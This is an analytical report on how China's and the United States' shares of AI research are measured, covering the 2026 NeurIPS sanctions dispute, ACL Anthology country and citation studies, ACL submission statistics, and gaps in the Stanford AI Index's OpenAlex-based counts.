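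The authorship totals have a gap of their own. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference and found almost 4,000 authors, or between six and seven per paper. At that rate Paper Copilot's 5,526 papers would have around 36,000 authorships, but its eight leading countries add up to only 26,167. Other countries supply about 13% of first authors, which is not enough to fill the gap. The site has probably failed to identify a country for several thousand authors. If those authors were spread evenly, the ratio between China and the United States would be about right, but if one country's researchers more often leave their profiles incomplete, it would not be. (Carnegie's 25,677 authors probably counts each person once, however many papers they wrote.)

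### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, the non-profit that runs the conference, released that year's handbook for authors, which explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The rule would have kept out papers by researchers at several Chinese technology companies. The handbook linked to a US government search tool for checking whether an organisation was under sanctions.

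The reaction in China was quick. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main society of computer scientists, opposed the rule and called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and to withhold services such as reviewing unless NeurIPS changed it. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference. Nan Jiang, a professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined to do so this time. These details come from the machine-written digest that Caixin publishes beside its article. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national body above China's scientific societies, then decided to stop recognising NeurIPS and funding participation in it. For many authors this was probably the more serious threat, since a paper that does not count towards a post or a grant is much less worth writing.

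NeurIPS backed down on 27 March, four days after releasing the handbook. In a statement on the *2026 Conference* (2026) page, the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. The tool they had linked to covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required them to apply. They changed the link and clarified the text.

The two versions of the clause applied different lists of organisations. The strictest American list, the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, names people and organisations with whom Americans may generally not do business. Other lists impose narrower restrictions, for example on exports to a company or investment in it. The first version covered representatives of anyone the linked tool treated as sanctioned, including organisations on the narrower lists. The corrected version covers only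 those that NeurIPS is legally required to refuse. The organisers described the corrected version as consistent with their own practice in earlier years and with the policies of the ACM and the IEEE, the two largest professional societies in computing and electrical engineering.

This explains how the rule could cover Chinese companies and the correction could exempt them. Caixin's digest describes Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC as SDN-listed. That appears to conflict with what NeurIPS wrote, because organisations on the SDN list would have stayed barred after the correction. All five have been on the narrower lists for years. The digest also says the SDN list had no Chinese universities on it, so the corrected clause should not affect most Chinese papers.

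Even the corrected policy may restrict reviewing more than it needs to. According to Caixin's timeline, the Treasury said in 2004 that authors under sanctions could receive ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but not services such as substantially rewriting a paper or co-writing it.

### Chinese participation in 2026

The dispute ended almost six weeks before the submission deadline of 6 May, so most authors in China would have had time to change their minds. As of the end of November, the organising committee still included a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

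No count of the 2026 submissions or accepted papers by country appears to have been published yet, and there is no direct evidence that Chinese submissions or acceptances fell. A large fall is unlikely, because total submissions rose by 42%, slightly more than the 38% of the year before, and accepted papers in the main track rose by 49%.

If China led 37% of the main-track papers in 2025, or about 1,960, and the same number in 2026, papers led from the rest of the world would have had to increase by almost 80% for the conference to reach 7,896. For comparison, American authorships grew by 30% between 2024 and 2025. A decline in Chinese papers would require even faster growth elsewhere.

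Such growth is possible in the present market for AI papers. ICML's main track almost doubled, from 3,260 papers in 2025, according to the ICML (2025) fact sheet, to 6,352 in 2026. NeurIPS grew about half as fast over the same year, which is a reason for some caution about its totals. Some Chinese authors may have sent their work to another conference, but a difference in acceptance rates could produce the same gap. A modest loss of Chinese papers, or slower growth in their number than there would otherwise have been, could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

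## NLP conferences and the ACL Anthology

China caught up with the United States earlier in NLP than at NeurIPS. Researchers in the two countries submitted almost the same number of papers to the ACL conference in 2019, and by 2021 China had about 60% more authorships there than the United States. At NeurIPS, the two countries did not have equal numbers of authorships until 2024.

NLP also has an unusually complete archive, which lets researchers trace its geography over decades. Their results should be interpreted with care because software inferred where most of the papers came from.

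### The ACL Anthology

The Association for Computational Linguistics runs the ACL Anthology, a free online archive of papers going back to 1965. It covers ACL, EMNLP, the North American conference NAACL, many workshops and the field's main journals, and had 71,568 papers by January 2022. Mohammad (2019), of the National Research Council Canada, charted its papers by year up to 2018. The Anthology leaves out NLP papers that appear at ICML, ICLR or local conferences that publish in languages other than English.

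The Anthology stores each paper's title, authors, year and venue, but not the authors' institutions, so anyone who wants to know the country has to get it from the PDF. For *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022), Rungta, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that extracted each paper's header, where authors print their affiliations, and looked for a country. If it found none, it compared the institution's name with a list of about 18,000 universities. As a last resort, it searched the header for the name of any country.

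The program found one country for 48,815 papers and several for 7,062. It found none for 14,818, or 21%. When Rungta and colleagues checked 1,000 random papers by hand, its output was exactly right for 845.

They argue that these errors do not favour any country, since their lists cover all countries and the mistakes come from the way each venue lays out its papers. This is less convincing for companies, because the program can identify a university's country from its name alone but the list includes no companies. A paper from an American firm that prints only a city and a state could easily end up without a country. Layout errors could also affect some countries more than others, since layouts differ between venues and some countries publish more at some venues than at others.

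Institutions in North America and Western Europe account for 65% of the papers, and those in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together account for 3.7%. These must be shares of the papers whose location the program could identify. If they were shares of all papers, then after subtracting the papers it could not locate, only about 10% would be left for China, Japan, India, South Korea, Australia, Eastern Europe and the Middle East together. Rungta and colleagues pooled all the years and did not publish each country's share over time, so their data can't be used to date China's rise.

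Rungta and colleagues report that citations to Central Asian papers have grown since 2013, but this result is probably due to a place-name error. Their list of countries puts "russian federation" in Eastern Europe and "russia" in Central Asia, so a Russian paper's region depends on how its authors write the country's name. Much of the reported growth may come from citations to Russian papers.

### The citation gap

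The main subject of their study is citations. They counted how often papers in the Anthology cite each other, using full counting for papers with authors in several countries. For each country and year they then calculated an average:

mean citations = (citations so far to the country's papers) / (number of the country's papers so far)

Among the ten countries with the most papers, the gap between the highest and lowest average citations per paper grew from 6.31 in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. The United States was far ahead, followed by Britain and Canada. Medians were much closer. In 2021 the median American paper had 6 citations and the median Indian paper had 3. Part of the American advantage therefore comes from a few heavily cited papers.

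To test whether some countries might have low citation averages only because their researchers publish at minor venues, Rungta and colleagues compared the median citations of each country's papers with the overall median at the same venue. The United States was above the venue's median at all 13 venues they examined, Britain at 10 and Germany at 6. Japan was below it at 12, and China and India at all 13.

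They did the same for ten subfields, which they identified from common pairs of words in titles. The American median was above the subfield's median in all ten, the British in five, the Chinese and Japanese in three and the Indian in one. Chinese and American researchers had published similar numbers of papers in some of these subfields, but the Chinese papers had fewer citations:

| Subfield | US papers | Chinese papers | US median citations | Chinese median citations |
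|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 82 | 65 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Dependency parsing | 96 | 68 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Relation extraction | 100 | 81 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Rungta and colleagues report that the citation gap persists after controlling for venue and subfield, but they controlled for each separately and did not fit a model that includes both. More importantly for China, neither comparison adjusts for the age of the papers. If every paper from two countries gains two citations a year, but one country's papers are ten years old on average and the other's are three, their averages will be 20 and 6, even though the papers are cited at the same rate. Chinese papers in the Anthology are probably newer on average than American ones, since China's output grew later, so the comparison probably exaggerates China's gap.

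Another of their analyses does compare papers of the same age. One or two years after publication, the best-cited and worst-cited of the ten countries differ by about 3.5 citations per paper, and after 15 years by about 23. But the data end in 2021, so the 15-year figure can only come from papers published by 2006 and is weak evidence about Chinese research of the past decade.

Rungta and colleagues did not investigate what causes the gap. It may arise because researchers in each country cite their compatriots most. Unequal access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run language models, may also contribute, since most NLP experiments now need them and laboratories with more GPUs can run experiments that others cannot.

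Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested how closely citations follow equipment. They took 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025, and had a language model find the type and number of GPUs that each paper mentions. On 400 papers that people had already annotated, it did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false answers, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 for getting both the type and number right. They then calculated each paper's capacity:

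capacity = largest value of (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU)

A paper that used eight GPUs in one experiment and two of the same type in another would count as having eight. The median paper's capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak capacity of four Nvidia A100 chips.

Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capacity had 84% to 90% of all capacity each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times the capacity ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Differences in capacity could therefore explain only a small part of a citation gap between countries, even if one country's laboratories typically had ten times as much.

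The study is missing a lot of data because only 38.5% of the papers state both the type and number of GPUs. It also measures the hardware that authors had but not how long they used it, so two groups with eight identical chips look the same even if one ran them for a day and the other for three months.

### Company researchers and the Mexican 5%

*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle et al., 2023) measured how much NLP research comes from technology companies. Its country figures are shares of company affiliations and exclude university researchers, so they do not represent the whole field.

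A group of researchers counted author affiliations in two ways. First, a program searched 78,187 Anthology papers from 1965 to 2022 for the names of the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list, and another program, geograpy3, identified countries from the place names in the affiliations. Second, five of the researchers picked one random author from each long and short paper at ACL 2022 and looked up where that person worked. Of the 681 authors in this sample, 30% worked in industry.

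| Country | Automatic count, 1965–2022 | Manual count, ACL 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 40% |
| China | 8% | 32% |
| Japan | 6% | outside the top five |
| Mexico | 5% | outside the top five |
| Australia | 5% | outside the top five |
| Germany | 5% | outside the top five |
| India | 4% | outside the top five |
| Italy | 4% | outside the top five |
| Britain | 3% | 5% |
| Israel | not listed | 4% |
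| Canada | not listed | 3% |

The Mexican figure is almost certainly too high. Abdalla and colleagues list it without comment, though they warn that automatic extraction is noisier than human annotation and that older papers contain many scanning errors. When they discuss countries with strong technology industries, they name the United States, China, Japan and Germany.

Figures from the ACL conference also make 5% implausible. In 2020, Mexico sent 3 of the 3,429 submissions, counting universities as well as companies, and none was accepted, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). Companies in Mexico could have published more in earlier decades or at smaller venues, but hardly enough to rank alongside those in Germany and ahead of those in Britain.

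The most likely explanation is that geograpy3 misidentified American place names. A program that finds "Mexico" in "New Mexico" may assign the affiliation to the wrong country, and many Californian cities, such as San Jose, where IBM has a research laboratory, have Spanish names that also occur in Mexico. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, but Abdalla and colleagues published their code and data, so other researchers could check.

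The rest of the automatic count has a similar problem. Its nine listed countries add up to 69%. The other 31% presumably belongs to countries with no more than 3% each, so there must be at least ten of them. In the manual count, the top five countries have 84%. Some of the difference is real, because the automatic count covers six decades and many venues, but misread place names would also spread affiliations over too many countries.

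Australia's 5% is easier to believe because Abdalla and colleagues found more joint papers between IBM and the University of Melbourne than between any other company and university.

Moving all the Mexican affiliations to the United States would raise the American share from 29% to 34%. China's share would stay at 8%, which is too low because the list of companies leaves out firms that are not publicly traded. One of these, Huawei, had 108 authorships at ACL 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *ACL 2022 Venue Overview*. So the difference between China's 8% and 32% reflects both real growth and a change of method.

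The eight-point American lead over China in the manual count may be due to chance. The count covers about 200 people, and a gap between two countries in a sample that size has a margin of error of about twelve points.

In Abdalla and colleagues' ACL 2022 sample, company ties were about as common in the United States as in China, and less common in Europe. In the United States, 35% of authors worked for companies, compared with 31% in China and 19% in Europe. Among professors, 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe had received company funding.

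### Attendees, members and authors

People also make mistakes when copying numbers. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, writes that 55% of authors in 2017 were from the Americas, 19% from Europe, Africa or the Middle East, and 23% from Asia or Oceania. The sentence comes just after a passage on the association's membership statistics and cites the same source.

That source is a page of diversity statistics on the association's website. ACL had no full membership statistics for 2017, so it used the 1,767 people who attended that year's conference in Vancouver, 969 of whom were from the Americas. The figures therefore describe attendees, not authors or members, and ACL warned on the page that this "probably introduces a geographical bias". Tint also quotes a figure of 24% for women among members, which comes from the same attendance data.

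The association later published the real membership totals. ACL's *Membership Report 2011-2021 Statistics* (2021) lists 2,949 members for 2017.

| Region | Attendees at ACL 2017 | Members in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 55% | 43% |
| Europe (for attendees, also the Middle East and Africa) | 19% | 36% |
| Asia-Pacific | 23% | 22% |

Among members rather than attendees, the Americas no longer have a majority, Europe's share is nearly twice as large, and Asia's is almost the same. This is because Europeans have to travel much farther than Americans to reach Vancouver, and they often join the association without crossing the Atlantic for a conference.

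Membership also depends on where conferences take place. In 2015, when ACL met in Beijing, its membership in Asia and the Pacific rose from 277 to 793, then fell to 493 the next year. ACL notes that 243 of the 2015 memberships came through registrations run from China.

Neither set of numbers is a good substitute for a count of authors. In 2020 the whole Asia-Pacific region had 24% of the association's members, while China alone supplied 32% of the submissions to the association's main conference. Estimating authorship from membership would therefore badly underestimate China's share.

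In a separate experiment, Tint counted authors, using the 50 people the Anthology's search engine ranked highest for each of several topics. Across twelve core NLP topics, 40% of the 600 authors worked in North America and 27% in Asia. The ranking favours people who have published a lot on a topic, so the sample represents established researchers better than the field as a whole.

### When China passed the United States at ACL

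The most reliable country figures come from the conference organisers. For ACL 2019 and ACL 2020, they used the country that each paper's contact author had entered in the submission system. ACL called this "clearly a simplification" in 2019, because a paper with authors in three countries counts towards only one of them. But this method needs no software to interpret place names, and unlike nearly all other counts, it includes rejected papers.

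Even this method leaves room for error. The 2020 table has three submissions from Venezuela with the country code VN, which belongs to Vietnam.

For later years, the best available figures are Paper Copilot's, from its *ACL 2021 Venue Overview* to its *ACL 2023 Venue Overview*. They probably count authorships, as its NeurIPS figures do. From 2022 they include Findings, a companion volume for papers that the chairs judge worth publishing but do not accept for the main conference. The shares for 2024 and 2025 are from Joanne (2025), *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, a post on a peer-review forum.

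| Year | Unit and counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Submissions, by contact author | 820 | 817 |
| 2020 | Submissions, by contact author | 1,039 | 1,084 |
| 2020 | Accepted papers, by contact author | 305 | 185 |
| 2021 | Authorships, main conference | 1,179 | 1,871 |
| 2022 | Authorships, with Findings | 1,759 | 2,620 |
| 2023 | Authorships, with Findings and industry track | 3,924 | 4,963 |
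| 2024 | First authors | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| 2025 | First authors | 14.0% | 51.3% |
| 2025 | All authors | 18.6% | 51.0% |

China took the lead in submissions in 2020, but the United States had far more papers accepted. The conference accepted 29.4% of American submissions and 17.1% of Chinese ones. At the American rate, China would have had about 319 papers accepted instead of 185.

The organisers cautioned that the numbers were too uneven for a fair comparison of acceptance rates. This is a good reason to ignore Israel's 40.9%, which comes from only 44 submissions, but it matters much less for the two largest countries, which sent more than 1,000 papers each. The gap between their rates is about seven times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The figures don't show what caused the gap. Many Chinese groups may have been new to the conference, and reviewers may have marked down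 papers in weaker English.

By 2021 China had 159 authorships for every 100 American ones. That number fell to 149 in 2022 and 126 in 2023. American companies may be part of the reason, since the 2023 figures include a track for industry papers and Amazon had more authorships that year than any other institution. Paper Copilot's figures also have gaps because, according to its ACL 2025 page, the site leaves the country blank when an author's affiliation is missing or ambiguous.

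Abdalla and colleagues counted authors manually, and their percentages for company researchers imply that their full ACL 2022 sample had about 10% more authors working in the United States than in China. Paper Copilot has China almost 50% ahead for the same conference. The results are less contradictory than they look because Abdalla and colleagues took one author per paper, which removes the effect of team size, and left out Findings. China probably had larger teams and more of the Findings papers, while the two countries were close to equal in the main conference.

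The first-author figures suggest the same for 2024, when the countries were one percentage point apart. The 2025 figures, 51% for China and 14% for the United States, are harder to accept. According to the forum post, submissions grew by 70% to 8,360, which means there were about 4,900 in 2024. If both years' percentages refer to submissions, the number of papers with an American first author fell from about 1,450 to 1,170, while the Chinese number nearly tripled. Perhaps the 2024 figures describe accepted papers and the 2025 figures describe submissions. In 2020, China had 24% of accepted papers and 32% of submissions, while the United States had 39% of accepted papers and 30% of submissions. China was very probably first in 2025, but its lead may be smaller than the post suggests.

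ACL has kept growing. Its 2026 conference received 12,148 submissions and accepted 2,296 for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings, according to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). The programme chairs' message in that volume does not give these numbers by country.

Any such breakdown depends on what counts as a submission. Authors now send papers to a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, and decide after seeing the reviews whether to commit them to the conference. In 2026 they committed 6,564 papers. The main conference accepted 18.9% of the papers reviewed, or 35% of those committed. If Chinese and American authors differed in how willing they were to commit papers with poor reviews, the comparison between the countries would depend on which rate one used.

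China caught up with the United States earlier at ACL than at NeurIPS, but the size of the gap depends on whether authorships or first authors are counted. China led in authorships at ACL by 2021, at least three years before it drew level at NeurIPS. The gap is smaller for first authors. The two countries were about equal at ACL in 2024, and China first led at NeurIPS in 2025.

One reason may be that NLP conferences opened up to Asian researchers sooner. Rungta and colleagues cite the American computational linguist Kenneth Church, who argued that EMNLP succeeded partly because its organisers made a point of accepting papers from Asia in the early 2000s, when few other conferences did. If so, Chinese researchers would have had more than a decade of experience with the field's conferences before the boom in language models began.

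## The Stanford AI Index: all AI papers, many without a country

The AI Index is an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its count of AI publications rises from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. In the 2026 edition, China has 17.8% of the total, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Another 39.3% have no country assigned because the database behind the count lacks a usable institution for their authors.

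China's lead over the United States is large enough to survive almost any assumption about the missing papers. Its size is much less certain.

### How a paper gets its country

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how the staff identify AI papers. They start with the publications that OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million, classifies as computer science. A program called the CSO Classifier then picks out those about AI, using a map of about 15,000 computer-science topics, 2,369 of them within AI. It searches each title and abstract for topic names and then for phrases close to them in meaning, discards topics that do not fit with the others, and adds the broader topics above those that remain. It classified 40.9% of computer-science papers from 2024 as AI.

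A paper that uses machine learning to study proteins can count only if OpenAlex treats it as computer science, because papers filed under other fields, such as biology, never reach the classifier.

The staff also matched the papers to DBLP, a curated computer science bibliography, to separate journal articles from conference papers. Even so, the text gives journals 62.8% of the 2024 papers, while the chart beside it shows 124,000 journal papers out of 258,000, or 48%.

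The AI Index counts each paper in the year of its latest version. A paper posted on arXiv in late 2023 and published in a journal in 2024 counts as a 2024 paper, so a later edition of the Index can move papers from one year to the next.

Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries using the list of countries that OpenAlex attaches to each author, some of them inferred from the author's recent work. Each listed country gets one count per paper. If the authors' affiliations are missing, the paper goes under "Unknown".

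This is full counting, so the countries' shares of the papers should add up to more than 100%, as they did in Sallan's count for ICLR 2025. But the AI Index shares for 2024 sum to exactly 100%, including the unknown papers and the rest of the world. The denominator must therefore be the total number of counts:

share of country c = (papers with an author in c) / (all country counts + unknown papers)

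China's 17.8% is its share of the counts. The share of AI papers with at least one author in China is somewhat higher.

### Between 18% and 57%

The country is known for 60.75% of counts. Dividing each country's share by that figure leaves out the unknown papers and raises China's share from 17.76% to 29.2%.

| Region | Published share, 2024 | Share without the unknowns | Lowest and highest possible |
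|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.76% | 29.2% | 17.8% to 57.0% |
| Europe | 11.05% | 18.2% | 11.1% to 50.3% |
| India | 7.55% | 12.4% | 7.6% to 46.8% |
| United States | 7.29% | 12.0% | 7.3% to 46.5% |
| Rest of the world | 17.10% | 28.1% | 17.1% to 56.4% |
| Unknown | 39.25% | | |

The middle column is right only if the papers without a country are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest. The last column gives the possible range without that assumption. China's share is 17.8% if none of those papers are Chinese and 57.0% if all of them are.

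The bounds help test the ranking, though neither extreme is plausible. China is 10.5 percentage points ahead of the United States. To catch up, the United States would need a share of the unknown papers about 27 points higher than China's, for example 40% against 13%. That would be surprising, because the United States has less than half as many papers as China among those with a known country.

The ratio between the two countries is similar under another definition of AI. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* uses OpenAlex's own AI label instead of the CSO Classifier and counts only works that OpenAlex lists as articles. In 2025, China appears on roughly twice as many of these papers as the United States. The AI Index ratio for 2024 is 2.4.

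The upper limit of 57% may be too high, because Stanford HAI does not specify how it counts a paper with one author in China and another whose institution is missing. If such a paper counts under both China and "Unknown", some of the unknown papers already have a country. A chart by world region also gives a different unknown share, 37.3%, which is two points lower than in the chart by country. Since both charts describe the same papers, the totals used to calculate the shares must differ by about 5%, perhaps because the charts count papers from several European countries differently.

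### Which papers lose their affiliations

To explain the missing countries, Stanford HAI refers readers to a 2024 study in *Scientometrics* that used the October 2022 release of OpenAlex. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study's results and reports that more than 60% of articles lacked institutional data. The gaps were worst in the social sciences and humanities, and newer articles were generally more complete than older ones. The missing data left Chinese institutions notably under-represented.

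That explains why OpenAlex has always had gaps, but it fits the AI Index poorly, because computer-science papers from 2024 are neither old nor in the humanities. Stanford HAI calls the rise to 39.3% a spike and says it probably reflects changes in the database.

Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, supports this with a study of 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers, all from 2018 to 2025. In the September 2025 release of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles from 2023 listed an institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. The decline began with articles from 2024. OpenAlex still had the papers and the authors' names, but many of the institutions were missing.

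Much of the problem comes from how publishers share data. They register their articles with Crossref, which issues permanent identifiers for papers, and OpenAlex draws on those records. Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the three largest publishers, do not send Crossref their authors' affiliations. Wiley, the other, does, and its coverage has been stable.

This can't be the whole explanation, since 94% of Elsevier's 2023 articles had an institution in the September release. OpenAlex must have been getting the information some other way and then stopped. Jahn also suspects technical faults, especially in the rebuilt database released in November 2025. In that version, only 84% of all 2023 articles and 54% of all 2025 articles had an institution, and 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles did. When Jahn looked up 500 of the incomplete Elsevier records in mid-December, about a quarter had already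 regained an affiliation.

The country shares in the AI Index therefore depend partly on the day its staff downloaded the data, a date they do not give. Someone who counted the same papers today could get a noticeably different share for China.

Institution data is much more complete in other parts of OpenAlex. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) matched articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, to the March 2026 release. Only 2.8% of first authors had no institution.

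The gaps also follow a pattern in another large sample. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), a study of how research leads to patents, found a country for 70.4% of 45.9 million papers with links to later patents, but for 95.2% of the 683,000 papers on the shortest routes from work funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent. Papers close to American-funded science are evidently better documented than the rest. If the same is true in AI, American papers make up a smaller share of the papers without a known country than of those with one.

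Preprints may bias the count in the opposite direction. In *Works not affiliated to university*, Gabor Schubert (2025) compared Stockholm University's own list of about 48,000 publications with OpenAlex. He found 8,000 of them in the database without a link to the university, and about half of those had no affiliation at all. Works other than journal articles seemed to have more gaps. About a quarter of the AI Index's papers for 2024 come from repositories such as arXiv. In 2020, North America had 36.3% of arXiv's AI papers and East Asia and the Pacific had 26.5%, according to the AI Index's 2021 edition. If many of these preprints have no country, the count is missing a relatively American group of papers.

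A breakdown by publisher of the AI papers of unknown country would do much to settle whether 29% is too low or too high for China, but nobody has published one. The earlier finding about Chinese institutions suggests that it is more likely too low, but that finding predates the losses at Elsevier.

### Where the 23.2% comes from

Some news reports on the 2026 edition give China 23.2% of the world's AI papers, but that figure comes from the 2025 edition and describes papers from 2023. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) is among the articles that give the current figure, 17.8%.

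Comparing the two suggests that China lost almost a quarter of its share in one year, but every country's share shrinks when more papers go under "Unknown". The United States had an even larger relative fall, from about 10.3% to 7.3% according to Stanford HAI, and missing data could account for all of it. If the United States had 12% of the papers with a known country in both years, a rise in unknown papers from about 14% of the total to 39% would lower its published share by the same amount.

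Going back further, the editions are even harder to join together, because Stanford HAI has changed its source several times.

| Edition | Papers from | Types of publication | Source | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2020 | Journal articles | Microsoft Academic Graph | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 2021 | Journal articles | CSET | 31.0% |
| 2023 | 2021 | Journal articles | CSET | 39.8% |
| 2025 | 2023 | All types, computer science only | OpenAlex | 23.2% |
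| 2026 | 2024 | All types, computer science only | OpenAlex | 17.8% |

The 2022 and 2023 editions both cover papers from 2021, using data from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown. Yet China's share is almost nine points higher in the 2023 edition, and the American share is 10.0% instead of 13.7%. The papers had already come out, so the difference comes from how CSET collected and classified them.

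China's numbers at NeurIPS and ACL grew strongly over these years, although the last column seems to show its share doubling and then halving.

The 2021 edition also counted papers differently. Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft has since closed, split credit for each paper equally among its countries, whereas the 2026 edition gives each country a full point. About 30% of the database's journal and conference affiliations had no country.

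By that method China overtook the United States in journal papers in 2017 (it had also led briefly in 2004) and in conference papers in 2019. That year American institutions still had four times as many authorships as Chinese ones at NeurIPS. The results differ because the AI Index covered a huge number of conferences, most of them far less selective. In 2020 American papers received 40.1% of all citations to AI conference papers, and Chinese papers received 11.8%.

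The 2021 edition also defined AI differently, counting only papers that Microsoft's software had tagged as "artificial intelligence". This left out three-quarters of the papers at the 2020 conference of AAAI, a major AI conference, so it probably left out many papers elsewhere.

### Research in Chinese

The AI Index covers only work in English, and a large part of Chinese science is in Chinese. According to *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 articles in 2023. Researchers in China published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, the best-known international list.

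OpenAlex would not fill this gap even if Stanford HAI dropped the language rule. Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAlex for the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core Chinese-language titles and found 734, or 37%. For those 734 journals, OpenAlex has about 1.5 million articles, or 24% of the 6.5 million in Wanfang, a large Chinese database. In industrial technology, the category that includes computing, OpenAlex has 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in them.

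More than 94% of these articles came from Microsoft Academic Graph, so OpenAlex has added few since that database closed. OpenAlex also labels most of them as English, which is a problem for any count meant to exclude Chinese-language articles.

There are enough mislabelled papers to distort China's totals across all the sciences. Zheng and colleagues found that the number of papers from China that OpenAlex labels as English rose to the American level by 2011, then fell sharply until 2016. In Scopus and Web of Science, the two main commercial databases, the number grew steadily over the same years.

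To find out why, Zheng and colleagues first checked whether OpenAlex had mistaken foreign institutions for Chinese ones. The 50 largest institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016 were all in China. They then found that 60% to 70% of China's papers between 2003 and 2011 came from CNKI, the country's largest database of journal articles, but almost none did by 2016. They read a sample of the CNKI papers that OpenAlex labels as English, and 99% were in Chinese. The software had presumably classified them by the English titles and abstracts that many Chinese journals print.

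This affects the early years of the AI Index series, which begins in 2013, halfway through the collapse. The classifier works from titles and abstracts, so it could easily have accepted Chinese-language AI papers that have English titles and abstracts. If so, China's share in 2013 and 2014 is too high compared with later years, and its growth since then looks smaller than it was. Stanford HAI may have removed these papers in some other way, but its description of the method does not mention doing so.

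From 2016 onwards, China's totals in OpenAlex are almost identical to those in Scopus and Web of Science, so switching to either would add little Chinese-language research. Both also favour English and established journals. They would, however, provide more complete affiliations and citations. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) reports that OpenAlex still records fewer references than Scopus.

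CSET's count, published in a tool called the Country Activity Tracker, may not be a better choice for Chinese research. *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), from Our World in Data, a British website that republishes such statistics, describes the 2025 version as covering both English- and Chinese-language publications. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the next version as limited to articles with an English title or abstract and warns that many Chinese journals are missing from the sources.

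CSET's newer rule still counts an article written in Chinese if it has an English abstract and CSET's sources include the journal. In principle, this is looser than the AI Index's rule. But neither rule counts articles with no English text, which are probably the furthest from international research. Like Stanford HAI, CSET counts a paper once for each country on it.

None of these indexes measures how much AI research China produces in all languages. Adding Chinese-language papers would almost certainly raise China's share, since few other countries have a domestic literature of that size. It would also add many papers that researchers elsewhere never read, so whether the higher share is more accurate depends on the purpose of the count.

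### The 100 most-cited papers

China also had the largest share of citations to AI papers in 2024, with 20.6%, ahead of Europe with 19.5% and the United States with 12.6%. The United States leads only among the most-cited papers.

Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Its staff take the 150 papers with the most citations in OpenAlex, compare them with Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, then review them and cut the list to 100. They also verify the authors' organisations, so missing affiliations, which distort the larger count, have little effect here. Each country represented on a paper gets one credit.

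The United States had 64 of these papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. The American lead shrank from 31 papers to five.

| Year | United States | China | Credits of the ten places listed | American share of credits | Chinese share of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 144 | 44% | 23% |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 128 | 45% | 27% |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 119 | 42% | 29% |
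| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 155 | 30% | 26% |

The fourth column gives the total credits for the ten countries and territories in Stanford HAI's chart. The total rose from 119 to 155 in 2024, so the most-cited papers had authors in more countries. China gained seven papers that year, but its share of the credits fell slightly. Much of its gain probably came from papers shared with other countries. The United States clearly declined on both measures, although most of the decline in its share of credits came in 2024.

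A list of 100 papers is also volatile. Australia had 2 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and Australian research can't have improved that much in a year. The 2024 papers have had little time to collect citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list can change as citations accumulate.

The way Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries could decide which country comes first in 2024. For this list, it assigns an organisation to the country of its headquarters, while its main count uses the location of the author's institution. A paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would therefore count as American here. Microsoft had five papers in the 2024 list. If three of them came only from the Beijing laboratory and had no other American or Chinese institution, counting them as Chinese would put China ahead by 44 to 43.

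The other is Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately from China. It had 15 papers in 2024, third after the United States and China. China's 41 papers probably already include some of these as joint papers, so a combined count would be between 41 and 56. That count would exceed the United States' if at least six of Hong Kong's 15 papers had no mainland institution on them.

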